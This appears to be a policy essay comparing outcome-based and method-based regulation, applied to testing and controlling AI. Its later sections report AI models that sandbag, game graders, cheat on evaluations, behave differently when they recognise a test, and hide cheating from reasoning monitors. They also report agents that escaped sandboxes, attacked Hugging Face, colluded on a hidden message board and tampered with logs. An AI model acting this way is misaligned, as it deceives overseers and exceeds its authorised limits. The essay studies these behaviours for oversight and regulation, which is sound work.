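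Language models have also been less safe in conditions that tests rarely covered. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University gave harmful requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It complied with fewer than 1 percent of them in English, but when the researchers translated the requests into several less common languages, at least one translation worked for 79 percent of them. Most of the safety work and most of the tests were in English, and OpenAI probably hadn't set out to game them. The gap between tested and untested requests could easily be wider where developers know roughly what a regulator will ask, as in China, where agencies coach them for the state's chatbot test. An evaluator can look for such gaps by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the language, and seeing whether the result changes.

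### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders rather than depositors bear the first losses. Riskier loans require more capital, which is expensive, so banks would rather hold less. From 2007, German regulators let banks with approved statistical models estimate for themselves how likely each borrower was to default.

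In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied banks that were moving their loans in stages from the old fixed formula to their own models. Each bank had some loans under each system, and the researchers could even compare loans to the same company. The banks' models underestimated default rates by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If 2.5 percent of borrowers default, an error of that size would understate the risk by a fifth to two-fifths. Loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often than the others but required less capital.

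Banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated to the regulator, which suggests that their lending staff knew the risk was higher and that the low estimates were not just bad forecasting. Underreporting was also worse at banks that had more to gain from it. This doesn't prove that any particular bank broke the law, because supervisors had approved the models and any one low estimate can be an honest mistake. Supervisors had both the estimates and the defaults, so they could have noticed the pattern, but only after enough borrowers had defaulted. In 2017 the international committee that sets these rules limited how much banks could gain from using their own models. Once the change is fully in force, these banks must count their risks as at least 72.5 percent of what the standard formula gives.

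Like the banks, most AI developers test themselves when they check for dangerous capabilities. They often choose the questions, decide how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and grade the answers. A team that stops trying a week early hasn't lied, but its report will make the model look less capable. Outsiders can't wait for an attack to check the report, as they could wait for loans to default. They could still compare it with what the company says about the same model when it has a reason to be accurate or even boastful, just as a bank has a reason to be accurate when it sets an interest rate. Suppose a developer tells drug companies that its model can plan a difficult experiment, and tells the regulator that it gives little help with biology. Both claims could be true if the model helps experts but not novices, but the regulator should ask the developer to explain the difference.

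### Chips designed to the limit

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached thresholds for both computing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. The data threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the rate of Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed but a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800 by reducing the data rate of its faster H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024.

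The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data limit and relying on computing performance, in total and relative to the size of the chip. Under the new formula, restrictions on some chips began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It was far slower than the H100 at calculation, but it could read its memory faster, which matters a great deal for running a model after training. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, and that summer it agreed to grant licences.

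In January 2026 the department went further and agreed to consider applications case by case for much faster chips, with limits of 21,000 on the score and 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory speed. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, the same as the H100, which the original rule had kept out of China. The January rule does cover memory speed, which the earlier formula had left out, as the H20 showed.

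Selling the A800, H800 and H20 was legal when Nvidia introduced them, and anyone could see from the specifications what it was doing. Whether this counts as gaming depends on the purpose of the rule. Nvidia did what the government wanted if the aim was only to keep Chinese firms from getting chips better than the limit, but if the aim was to stop those firms from training leading models, the A800 and H800 defeated it while complying with the rule's wording.

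A developer does the same thing when it stops training just short of a computing threshold, or when its model scores slightly below the level at which its own safety plan requires stronger protections. With thousands of products, a regulator could look for a suspicious cluster just below the limit, but only a few frontier models come out each year, so one score just under the limit could easily be chance. The regulator would learn more by asking for the scores of earlier versions and what changed between them.

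### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks AI models by popular vote. Visitors type a question and pick the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the platform turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Companies advertise their positions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that the platform let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

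Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and chance moves each rating up or down by a typical 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that tests one version gets no such boost. Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of all the platform's voting data, which could help them train models that voters like. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of the companies concerned.

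The platform disputed several of the paper's figures and rejected the charge of unfairness. It said that any company could ask for private tests, and that these help developers find the version people prefer. It compared the complaint to calling a basketball league unfair because its best shooter scores more often than the average player. This is a good reply where the versions really differ, since picking the best one is ordinary product development. It doesn't address the part of the lead that comes from luck, although new votes after release will gradually remove that part. Readers of the ranking also couldn't tell how many attempts a company had made to get its score, though the platform knew the number and could have published it.

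The version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place was an experimental one tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version for download, which came 32nd when the platform ranked it. Car regulators knew this problem by the 1970s, when Chrysler certified what He and Jin call a "golden car", a perfectly adjusted prototype whose low emissions ordinary cars could not match after daily use and maintenance. Meta broke no law, but the platform said that Meta had not followed its policy as intended, and changed the policy.

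Repeated attempts can greatly increase a model's chance of passing a safety test. If the test requires a model to refuse at least 98 percent of 2,000 dangerous questions, a model whose true refusal rate is 97.5 percent has about an 8 percent chance of passing on one random set of questions. If the developer can try 20 fresh sets and report the best one, the chance rises to more than 80 percent, and the report will still be accurate in every detail.

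### Coglianese's case for keeping outcome requirements

In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese lists gaming and fraud among four pitfalls of performance standards. Another is that firms aim to pass the test rather than achieve its purpose. Regulators who set a single target may also overlook other things that matter. Finally, flexible rules don't end conflict. Companies and campaigners have sued the EPA over its emission limits many times. Coglianese accepts that any rule can have these problems, but thinks performance standards may make some of them more likely because they direct so much attention to a narrow goal.

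He writes that performance standards may still be the best choice in some settings, provided regulators expect these problems and watch for them. In *The Law of the Test*, Coglianese and Nash (2017) similarly advise policymakers to "temper their enthusiasm" and stay constantly vigilant.

The later history of diesel engines supports this view. When the EPA tightened its limits in 2001, it expected truck makers to use a device that traps nitrogen oxides. It discouraged the fluid system that nearly all of them eventually chose, partly because drivers might not refill the tank. That worry was sensible, but prescribing the EPA's preferred device would have forced truck makers to use a technology they found worse. According to the NRDC comments, emissions from large off-road diesel vehicles have fallen by more than 77 percent since 2000, while their fuel use has risen by more than 30 percent. That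 is roughly 82 percent less pollution per gallon. Nobody knows how prescriptive rules would have done over the same period, but these are good results for a kind of rule that the industry has gamed more than once.

The EPA could correct its tests because engineers could attach an instrument to a truck and measure its pollution directly. Regulators have no such instrument for the worst AI harms, so they will have to check how many times developers ran a test and whether the version they tested is the one they sell.

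## AI systems that behave differently when tested

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect when a diesel car was being tested, and investigators could later read that software. An AI model may detect a test without anyone programming it to, because its training data includes a great deal of writing about how people test AI models. It may also have learned in training to do whatever scores well, although nobody at the firm wanted it to. Either tendency can make a test result misleading even when the developer is honest.

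### Recognising a test, holding back and pleasing the grader

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, correct or not, that someone is testing it. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." A remark like this is the simplest evidence of awareness, whether it appears in an answer or in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can check for this by giving the model a mixture of test conversations and real ones and seeing whether it sorts them better than chance. Awareness does no harm by itself, since the model may behave as it would have anyway.

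Deliberately scoring below one's ability is often called sandbagging. It matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. To show it, researchers need evidence that the model could have done better and that it held back for a reason. A higher score after a change of instructions isn't enough, because Kojima's arithmetic prompts greatly raised the score of a model that had presumably been trying all along. The reason may appear in the chain of thought. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic disclosed about its Claude Mythos Preview. The model had obtained a task's correct answers without permission, and it submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

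Reward-seeking means working out what a grader rewards and acting on that. The grader is usually the automated process that scores a model's work during training, but it can also be an evaluator or a monitor. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In an early example, an AI system playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points, hacking its reward without any concept of a grader. A reward-seeker might consider cheating on a coding test, conclude that the grader would notice, and do the work properly. An ordinary test can't distinguish that model from an honest one, so researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

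### How training can produce a habit nobody asked for

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. Anything that tends to accompany success spreads along with it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is

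change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here w is an attempt's score, and z is 1 if the attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Cov is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when attempts that show the trait score higher on average than those that don't.

Suppose a developer rewards a model only for success, and the model reasons about its grader in 10 percent of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the rest. If training reweights attempts in proportion to their success, the share that include reasoning about the grader rises by about 1.8 percentage points in one round. This is the covariance between such reasoning and success (0.009) divided by the average score (0.51). If the advantage lasts for 20 rounds, the share reaches about 81 percent.

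Real training is messier than this, but the equation closely matched the changes in a small simulation. A trait that earned no reward of its own became more common if it accompanied good actions and less common if it accompanied bad ones. It couldn't spread if no attempt showed it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring these training pressures. Teun van der Weij and others at Apollo Research wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue for the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The reasoning is that a trick for one kind of task helps only with that task, while working out what the grader rewards helps with nearly all of them. If this is right, a developer can't get rid of reward-seeking just by training on more kinds of task, and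 doing so might make it worse.

### An experiment with false beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure reward-seeking directly. They had a language model write thousands of fake documents, such as memos, blog posts and training manuals, about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy tends to do what it learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers taught the preferences through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. Some models did when the researchers tried it.

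The researchers began with matters of taste, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They took four checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of the training of OpenAI's o3 model and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, whether its opponent was the leadership, users or a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed much less from checkpoint to checkpoint. The later checkpoints had therefore not just become more responsive to documents in general.

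The researchers then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

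The 9 percent rate is more worrying than the 87 percent rate. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the belief that the grader wanted honesty made it mostly honest. A model like that would do very well on an honesty test it recognised as a test.

These checkpoints had no safety training, so they were not the o3 that OpenAI sold. The evidence of a trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The method passed some checks. When the researchers trained models to please a known party, the method usually identified that party, although it often failed for the model trained to please users. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tasks. On a question of coding style, the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards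 the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The model based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, but could not reproduce the main result. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, but the method is also hard to set up. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before it worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could be due to a poor set-up. So far, there is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but much less evidence about how often it does.

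### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. For each of 20 models, the measure averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

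OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 percent. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller ones could be. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8, so a regulator with a pass mark of 5 percent couldn't be sure whether the model's true rate was above or below it. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to developers.

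A low cheating rate could mean that a model rarely cheats, or that it rarely cheats when it suspects a test. Test results for an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, give some reason to worry about the second possibility. Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast.

The models with low cheating rates don't always lead on Gray Swan's other tests, as they probably would if test recognition explained most of those low rates. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, a test on which Faisal says the ranking "flips". This is only weak evidence, since the two tests require different skills, but it suggests that the scores measure more than a general ability to recognize tests.

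Cheating also distorts tests of ability but, unlike deliberate underperformance, it inflates scores. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and had the record of every run audited. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Instructions not to cheat, with a list of banned behaviour and a threat of automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more. When a regulator tests for dangerous abilities, cheating makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. The mistake is less safe when a high score is supposed to show that a model is competent enough for a job, because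 an incompetent model could pass.

Auditors can also miss cheating. According to Kouremetis, an earlier review by NIST, the US standards institute, found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from one hacking benchmark. NIST warned that its figures included only what its current tool had detected.

### An attack aimed at the scorer

In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines what the agents did and why. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them under contract, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

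About 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to be isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the number of agents that took part in the attack at 700. The investigators inferred that the motive was to learn how the scorer worked.

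Unlike Volkswagen's cars, which behaved well because of the test, these agents did harm because of it. Meinke argues that reward-seeking explains this better than simple reward hacking. Training had surely never rewarded an attack on Hugging Face, so the agents must have worked out that it might help their score. That seems plausible, but a test of their ability to break into computers may also have encouraged them to treat any computer as a target. Six days was little time to separate these explanations, and the evidence was unreliable. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

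The incident also shows the weakness of testing one agent at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. These agents did not have to recognise a test to behave differently. A developer could find almost no cheating when testing a model alone, then sell it to customers who run it in teams.

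### Reasons to take good results seriously

A model that recognises a test may behave just as well in real use. A careful nurse knows when an inspector is on the ward and treats patients the same way after the inspector leaves. A model that often suspects it is being tested may also suspect this during real use, and behave well as a result. This suspicion gives some protection against ordinary misconduct, but it isn't very reliable, because a model that mistakes a real hospital's computers for a simulation might also take risks it would otherwise avoid.

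Some measured failures have also become less common in realistic settings. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use, which should be harder to identify as tests than invented scenarios. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on the test, but it is weaker evidence about real use, because a test modelled on a famous incident may be fairly easy to recognise. In a September update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings"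 and that this absence should be read alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

Besides reading what a model writes about itself, researchers can compare its behaviour under different conditions, as Højmark and colleagues did, or inspect the activity inside the network. Their paper cites two examples of such inspection from Anthropic's system cards. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader and pushed the model's activity away from it. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is good evidence that the representation had been affecting its behaviour. These methods are still new, and a model may be aware of a grader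 even when researchers find no internal signs of it.

### What a pass mark rewards

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 40 percent of an evaluator's scenarios, the evaluator will measure a failure rate of 3 percent, because the model misbehaves only in the other 60 percent. Now suppose the regulator sets a maximum failure rate of 1 percent, and the developer keeps training the model on similar scenarios until it passes.

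Training could lower the measured failure rate to 1 percent by reducing the underlying rate to about 1.7 percent, or by leaving the underlying rate at 5 percent and teaching the model to recognise 80 percent of the scenarios as tests. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, the second outcome would mean three times as much misbehaviour in use. The developer doesn't choose between these outcomes and may not know which one it got, because it only sees the measured rate fall.

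The regulator could ask for the failure rate among only the runs where the model shows no sign of recognising the test. In this example, that would be 1.7 percent for the first model and 5 percent for the second, provided the signs were reliable. But if the regulator also limited visible signs of recognition, developers would have a reason to train those away too, and the model might still recognise tests without showing it. The measurement is more useful if nobody trains the model against it.

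A pass mark is still useful. A model that cheats in 62.8 percent of runs has failed whether or not it recognised the test, and requiring its developer to fix that would almost certainly help. As with a search for a dangerous ability, a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, and it becomes weaker still as models get better at recognising tests.

### A defeat device nobody designed

A legislator might respond by forbidding developers to build models that behave well only under test. If the ban required proof of intent, it would apply to a developer that deliberately copied Volkswagen, but it might not apply when a model had learned the same behaviour. Learned behaviour is spread across the model's parameters, so there may be no instruction to find and nobody who decided on it.

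Investigators could still look for the cause of the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Even if investigators traced the misbehaviour to a training run, they might learn only that the developer had rewarded success on coding tasks, as every frontier developer does.

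The ban could instead cover developers that knew, or should have known, about the difference. It would then apply to a company whose managers released a model even though its own researchers had measured growing reward-seeking. But requiring actual knowledge would give companies a reason not to measure the difference. A "should have known" standard avoids that problem only if the field recognises a set of checks that a careful developer would have run, and it has barely begun to agree on one.

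A ban based on effects would not depend on what anyone knew. It could forbid the sale of a model that behaves materially less safely in use than in its official tests, whatever the cause. The regulator would need samples of real use to compare with the tests, and would have to allow for innocent differences, such as the extra care a model should take when talking to a child. The rule would also penalise some developers for a fault they had tried hard to find. Treating this as a criminal offence would be harsh, but requiring them to withdraw the model and fix it would be reasonable.

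## What fixed methods secure and how they fail

An inspector who checks a method looks at what the firm did, such as whether it connected a training computer to the internet. The model's behaviour doesn't affect that evidence, whereas a model that recognises a test can mislead an evaluator about how it behaves. This gives prescriptive requirements an extra advantage with AI.

Food safety illustrates those other advantages. Under the usual American rules, restaurants must heat poultry to 165°F. First-time restaurant owners know exactly what to do, and cooks and inspectors can check the temperature with a thermometer, whereas they couldn't count the salmonella in a piece of chicken. Factories that cook poultry must instead meet an outcome requirement, which is to kill all but about one in ten million salmonella bacteria. A factory that designs its own process needs microbiologists to show that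 it works.

Proving that its own safeguard is good enough costs a small firm about as much as a large one. If the proof costs $3 million, that is 0.03 percent of yearly sales for a company that sells $10 billion and 30 percent for one that sells $10 million. A small AI developer would also find it easier to follow an instruction than to hire a team to produce that proof.

The temperature rule works because microbiologists had already measured how heat kills salmonella, so restaurants can rely on those tests. Aviation regulators rely on prescribed methods for software even though nobody can run the equivalent test.

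### Aviation software, from Level A to Level E

Most makers of airliner software get approval by following DO-178C. An industry body first published the document in 1982, rewrote it completely in 1992 and finished the current version in 2011, according to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA. Testers can't show in any practical length of time that software meets aviation's limit on catastrophic failures, and DO-178C doesn't require them to. Instead, it bases the amount of work required on the worst effect that faulty software could have on the aircraft. Engineers can often work out that effect from the aircraft's design, even when they can't estimate how likely it is.

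| Level | Worst effect on the aircraft | Objectives | Main work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | As Level B, plus tests showing that each condition in a decision matters |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | As Level C, plus tests of every decision both ways and more independent checking |
| C | Major | 62 | As Level D, plus checks of the detailed design and tests that run every statement |
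| D | Minor | 26 | Plan the work, control versions, and test the software against its main requirements |
| E | None | 0 | None |

The testing rules are specific. Suppose a program raises the panels that slow an aircraft after landing, but only if the pilot has armed them and the wheels are either carrying weight or spinning. At Level C, one test in which the panels rise would be enough, because it would run every statement. Level B also requires a test in which they stay down. At Level A, the maker must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes tests of four of the eight possible combinations. A decision with 20 conditions has more than a million combinations, but 21 tests could be enough.

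None of this work produces a failure rate. Airliner software has an excellent record, but there is little direct evidence of how much the standard contributes to it. Airliners also have backup systems and pilots, and their designs change slowly. Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the argument that connects DO-178C's objectives to safety, because the document mostly leaves it implicit. They found that the reasoning was hard to discern and that it depends on work done elsewhere, including the system requirements given to programmers and a separate safety process.

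Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much that other work matters. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The software worked as Boeing had specified, so more careful programming would not have fixed Boeing's mistakes. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as "major", two steps below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds.

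Matching the work to the worst possible harm could carry over to AI, but much of the work itself could not. An engineer can establish that the software in a seat-back screen can't bring down an aircraft, but the worst effect of a general-purpose model depends on who uses it and what they connect it to. DO-178C's tests make little sense for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from learned weights rather than branches written by a programmer. A handful of prompts might run nearly every line of the program that operates the model, so a developer could report almost complete coverage without learning how the model will respond to the next prompt.

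### Three properties in place of 71 objectives

Lynx, which sells software for aircraft, reports that DO-178C's detractors call it "safety by checklist" and complain that it prescribes unnecessary work while sometimes missing what matters. In 2015 a group of specialists began looking for a shorter statement of what all the work was supposed to achieve. They settled on three Overarching Properties, which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out in full:

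- **Intent:** the behaviour that the engineers wrote down is the behaviour people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the engineers wrote down, in the conditions it can be expected to meet.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product beyond what the written behaviour needs does no unacceptable harm.

These are properties of the product, so they are closer to outcomes than DO-178C's objectives are. They would also have directed attention to the failure on the 737 MAX, which was one of intent. But by Hemenway's criteria they lack a number and a test, so someone still has to decide what evidence would show that a product has them. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) explains how to make that case and how to judge it.

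According to *Overarching Properties*, a page by the consultancy Patmos, the FAA wanted to publish the properties as an acceptable means of compliance alongside DO-178C, but several foreign authorities had reservations about how they could recognise it. In 2021 supporters still hoped for the FAA's formal acceptance. The slow progress is understandable, because an official can check DO-178C's 71 objectives one by one but needs much more judgement to decide whether an argument for "intent" is convincing. The FAA's staff had the same trouble with the rewritten rules for small aircraft.

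### Military standards return to space

The US armed forces ran something close to an experiment in removing fixed methods. After Defense Secretary Perry restricted military specifications in 1994, the Air Force went further in its space programmes by giving contractors control as long as the system met high-level performance requirements, an approach called Total System Performance Responsibility. Officials described their role as "insight, not oversight", according to Lewis, Hastings and colleagues (2019), in *Acquisition Reform Regimes on Their Own Terms*.

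The best-known programme to suffer was SBIRS High, a set of satellites for detecting missile launches by their heat. At a Pentagon meeting in 2002, the programme's manager revealed that he had received no warning of the contractor's growing technical and cost problems. A joint task force of the Defense Science Board and the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board reviewed SBIRS High and two other space programmes, and condemned the way the Air Force had managed SBIRS High. In 2003 the commander of the Air Force's space acquisition centre ordered greater use of specifications and standards in new contracts, to counter the trend away from them. The first of the programme's main satellites reached orbit in 2011, about nine years late.

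Rockets had been failing too. The Space Review lists a missile-warning satellite launched on a Titan IVB on 9 April 1999 among the decade's failures. Three weeks later, another Titan IVB left a communications satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 in the flight software. The National Interest's *Space Force is Forgetting Recent History* recounts that the Air Force halted launches while former chief of staff Larry Welch led a review. One suspected cause was complacency after a decade of successes.

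Cost figures seem to support the case for standards, but other things changed in the same period that could also explain them. Lewis and colleagues cite a study in which the unit cost of defence programmes grew by an average of 66 percent during the reform years of 1994 to 2000, compared with 36 percent before and 19 percent after. During the reform years, defence budgets were falling and Congress cut the acquisition workforce by 15 percent, partly on the theory that simpler procedures needed fewer people. After 2001 the department relied on contractors even more heavily, yet average cost growth fell. The reform years also produced a widely praised kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones.

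The launch failures are even weaker evidence. The Titan IV was designed before 1994, and a rule requiring someone to check each constant helps only if people follow it. The withdrawal of standards probably contributed to the problems with SBIRS High, but the loss of people who could have noticed them may have mattered as much. Satellites are also a hard case for outcome requirements because the decisive test comes after launch, when repairs are usually impossible. Rules about parts, inspections and ground tests give the buyer information early enough to act on it.

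### Lifeboats, headlamps and passwords

Fixed methods can stop working when the thing they regulate changes. In 1912, British law set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, using a scale from 1894 that stopped at 10,000 tons. Ships above that size needed 16 boats. The *Titanic*, at about 46,000 tons, carried 20 boats, more than the law required, but they had room for 1,178 people, only about half the number on board. An international convention of 1914 replaced the scale with a required outcome, that everyone on board have a place in a lifeboat.

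An old rule can also forbid a better design. American regulations required car headlamps to be sealed units, which were an improvement in 1940 because their reflectors stayed clean. The regulations kept carmakers from selling headlamps with replaceable bulbs until 1983, though European drivers had been using halogen ones since the 1960s.

Password rules show how people can meet a requirement without achieving its purpose. Guidance from NIST in 2003 led many organisations to require a capital letter, a digit and a symbol, and to make people change their passwords every few months. A computer can check all of this perfectly. Many people chose something like "Password1!", then changed it to "Password2!" three months later. These passwords followed the rules, but any competent attacker would guess them. NIST dropped the advice in 2017, and its original author said he regretted much of it.

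Compliance can also protect a firm from blame. The *Titanic*'s owners could truthfully say they had exceeded the legal requirement. In most American negligence cases, obeying a regulation is only evidence of care, but it can defeat a claim altogether, as when the First Circuit barred Patricia Wood's claim against General Motors. A contractor who follows a buyer's defective plans gets similar protection under *Spearin*. This protection is fair to a firm that had no choice, but it gives firms less reason to deal with dangers they find that the rule doesn't cover.

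AI rules could fail in each of these ways, and probably sooner, because AI changes faster than ships or headlamps did. The risk varies a great deal by method.

### Cutting the connection and stopping the model

In September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it, and ran for 2.5 hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). On 18 November OpenAI described its precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also halts if the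 system itself goes down.

These are one company's practices, but a government could require either. The halt would be a performance specification, like a rule that requires a shutdown within sixty seconds. The ban on internet access is a method, at least if it means that the developer must build its network without a connection. A drafter could instead specify an outcome by writing that no model in training may reach the internet. The September escape would have broken that rule, but a developer that had built the required sandbox might still have complied with a rule about methods.

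The number in the halt requirement measures only part of what the public cares about. OpenAI's 35 seconds start when someone or something decides to intervene. If nobody notices an escape for two hours, the model runs for two hours and 35 seconds. Even a prompt halt allows some activity when many copies are running. In 35 seconds, the 1,200 agents on the message board in July could have done nearly 12 hours of work between them. A regulator would do better to stage an escape without warning the people on duty and time the whole sequence from escape to halt.

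Disconnection works even if a model is deceptive or recognises every test. An inspector can trace the cables, read the firewall settings and compare them with traffic logs. Disconnection is not a guarantee, since the Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, got into Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives. The rule would also need careful wording, because a developer could obey a ban on "live internet access" by connecting its training computers only to an internal server, even if that server was itself online and a capable model could break through it.

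Requiring isolation would also have drawbacks. A model that will later use the web would have to practise on saved or simulated pages, which may prepare it poorly for live ones. A small developer that rents its computers can't unplug them, so it would depend on its cloud provider to offer an isolated network.

### Leaving a model's reasoning alone

Another proposed rule would forbid developers to penalise a model during training for the reasoning it writes in its chain of thought. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read another's reasoning to catch it cheating on coding tasks. This monitor caught 95 percent of two common kinds of cheating, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60 percent. The researchers then penalised the model for reasoning about cheating. With enough of this training, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Later that year about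 40 researchers from leading AI companies and other institutions, led by Tomek Korbak, urged developers to consider how their training decisions affect the readability of models' reasoning.

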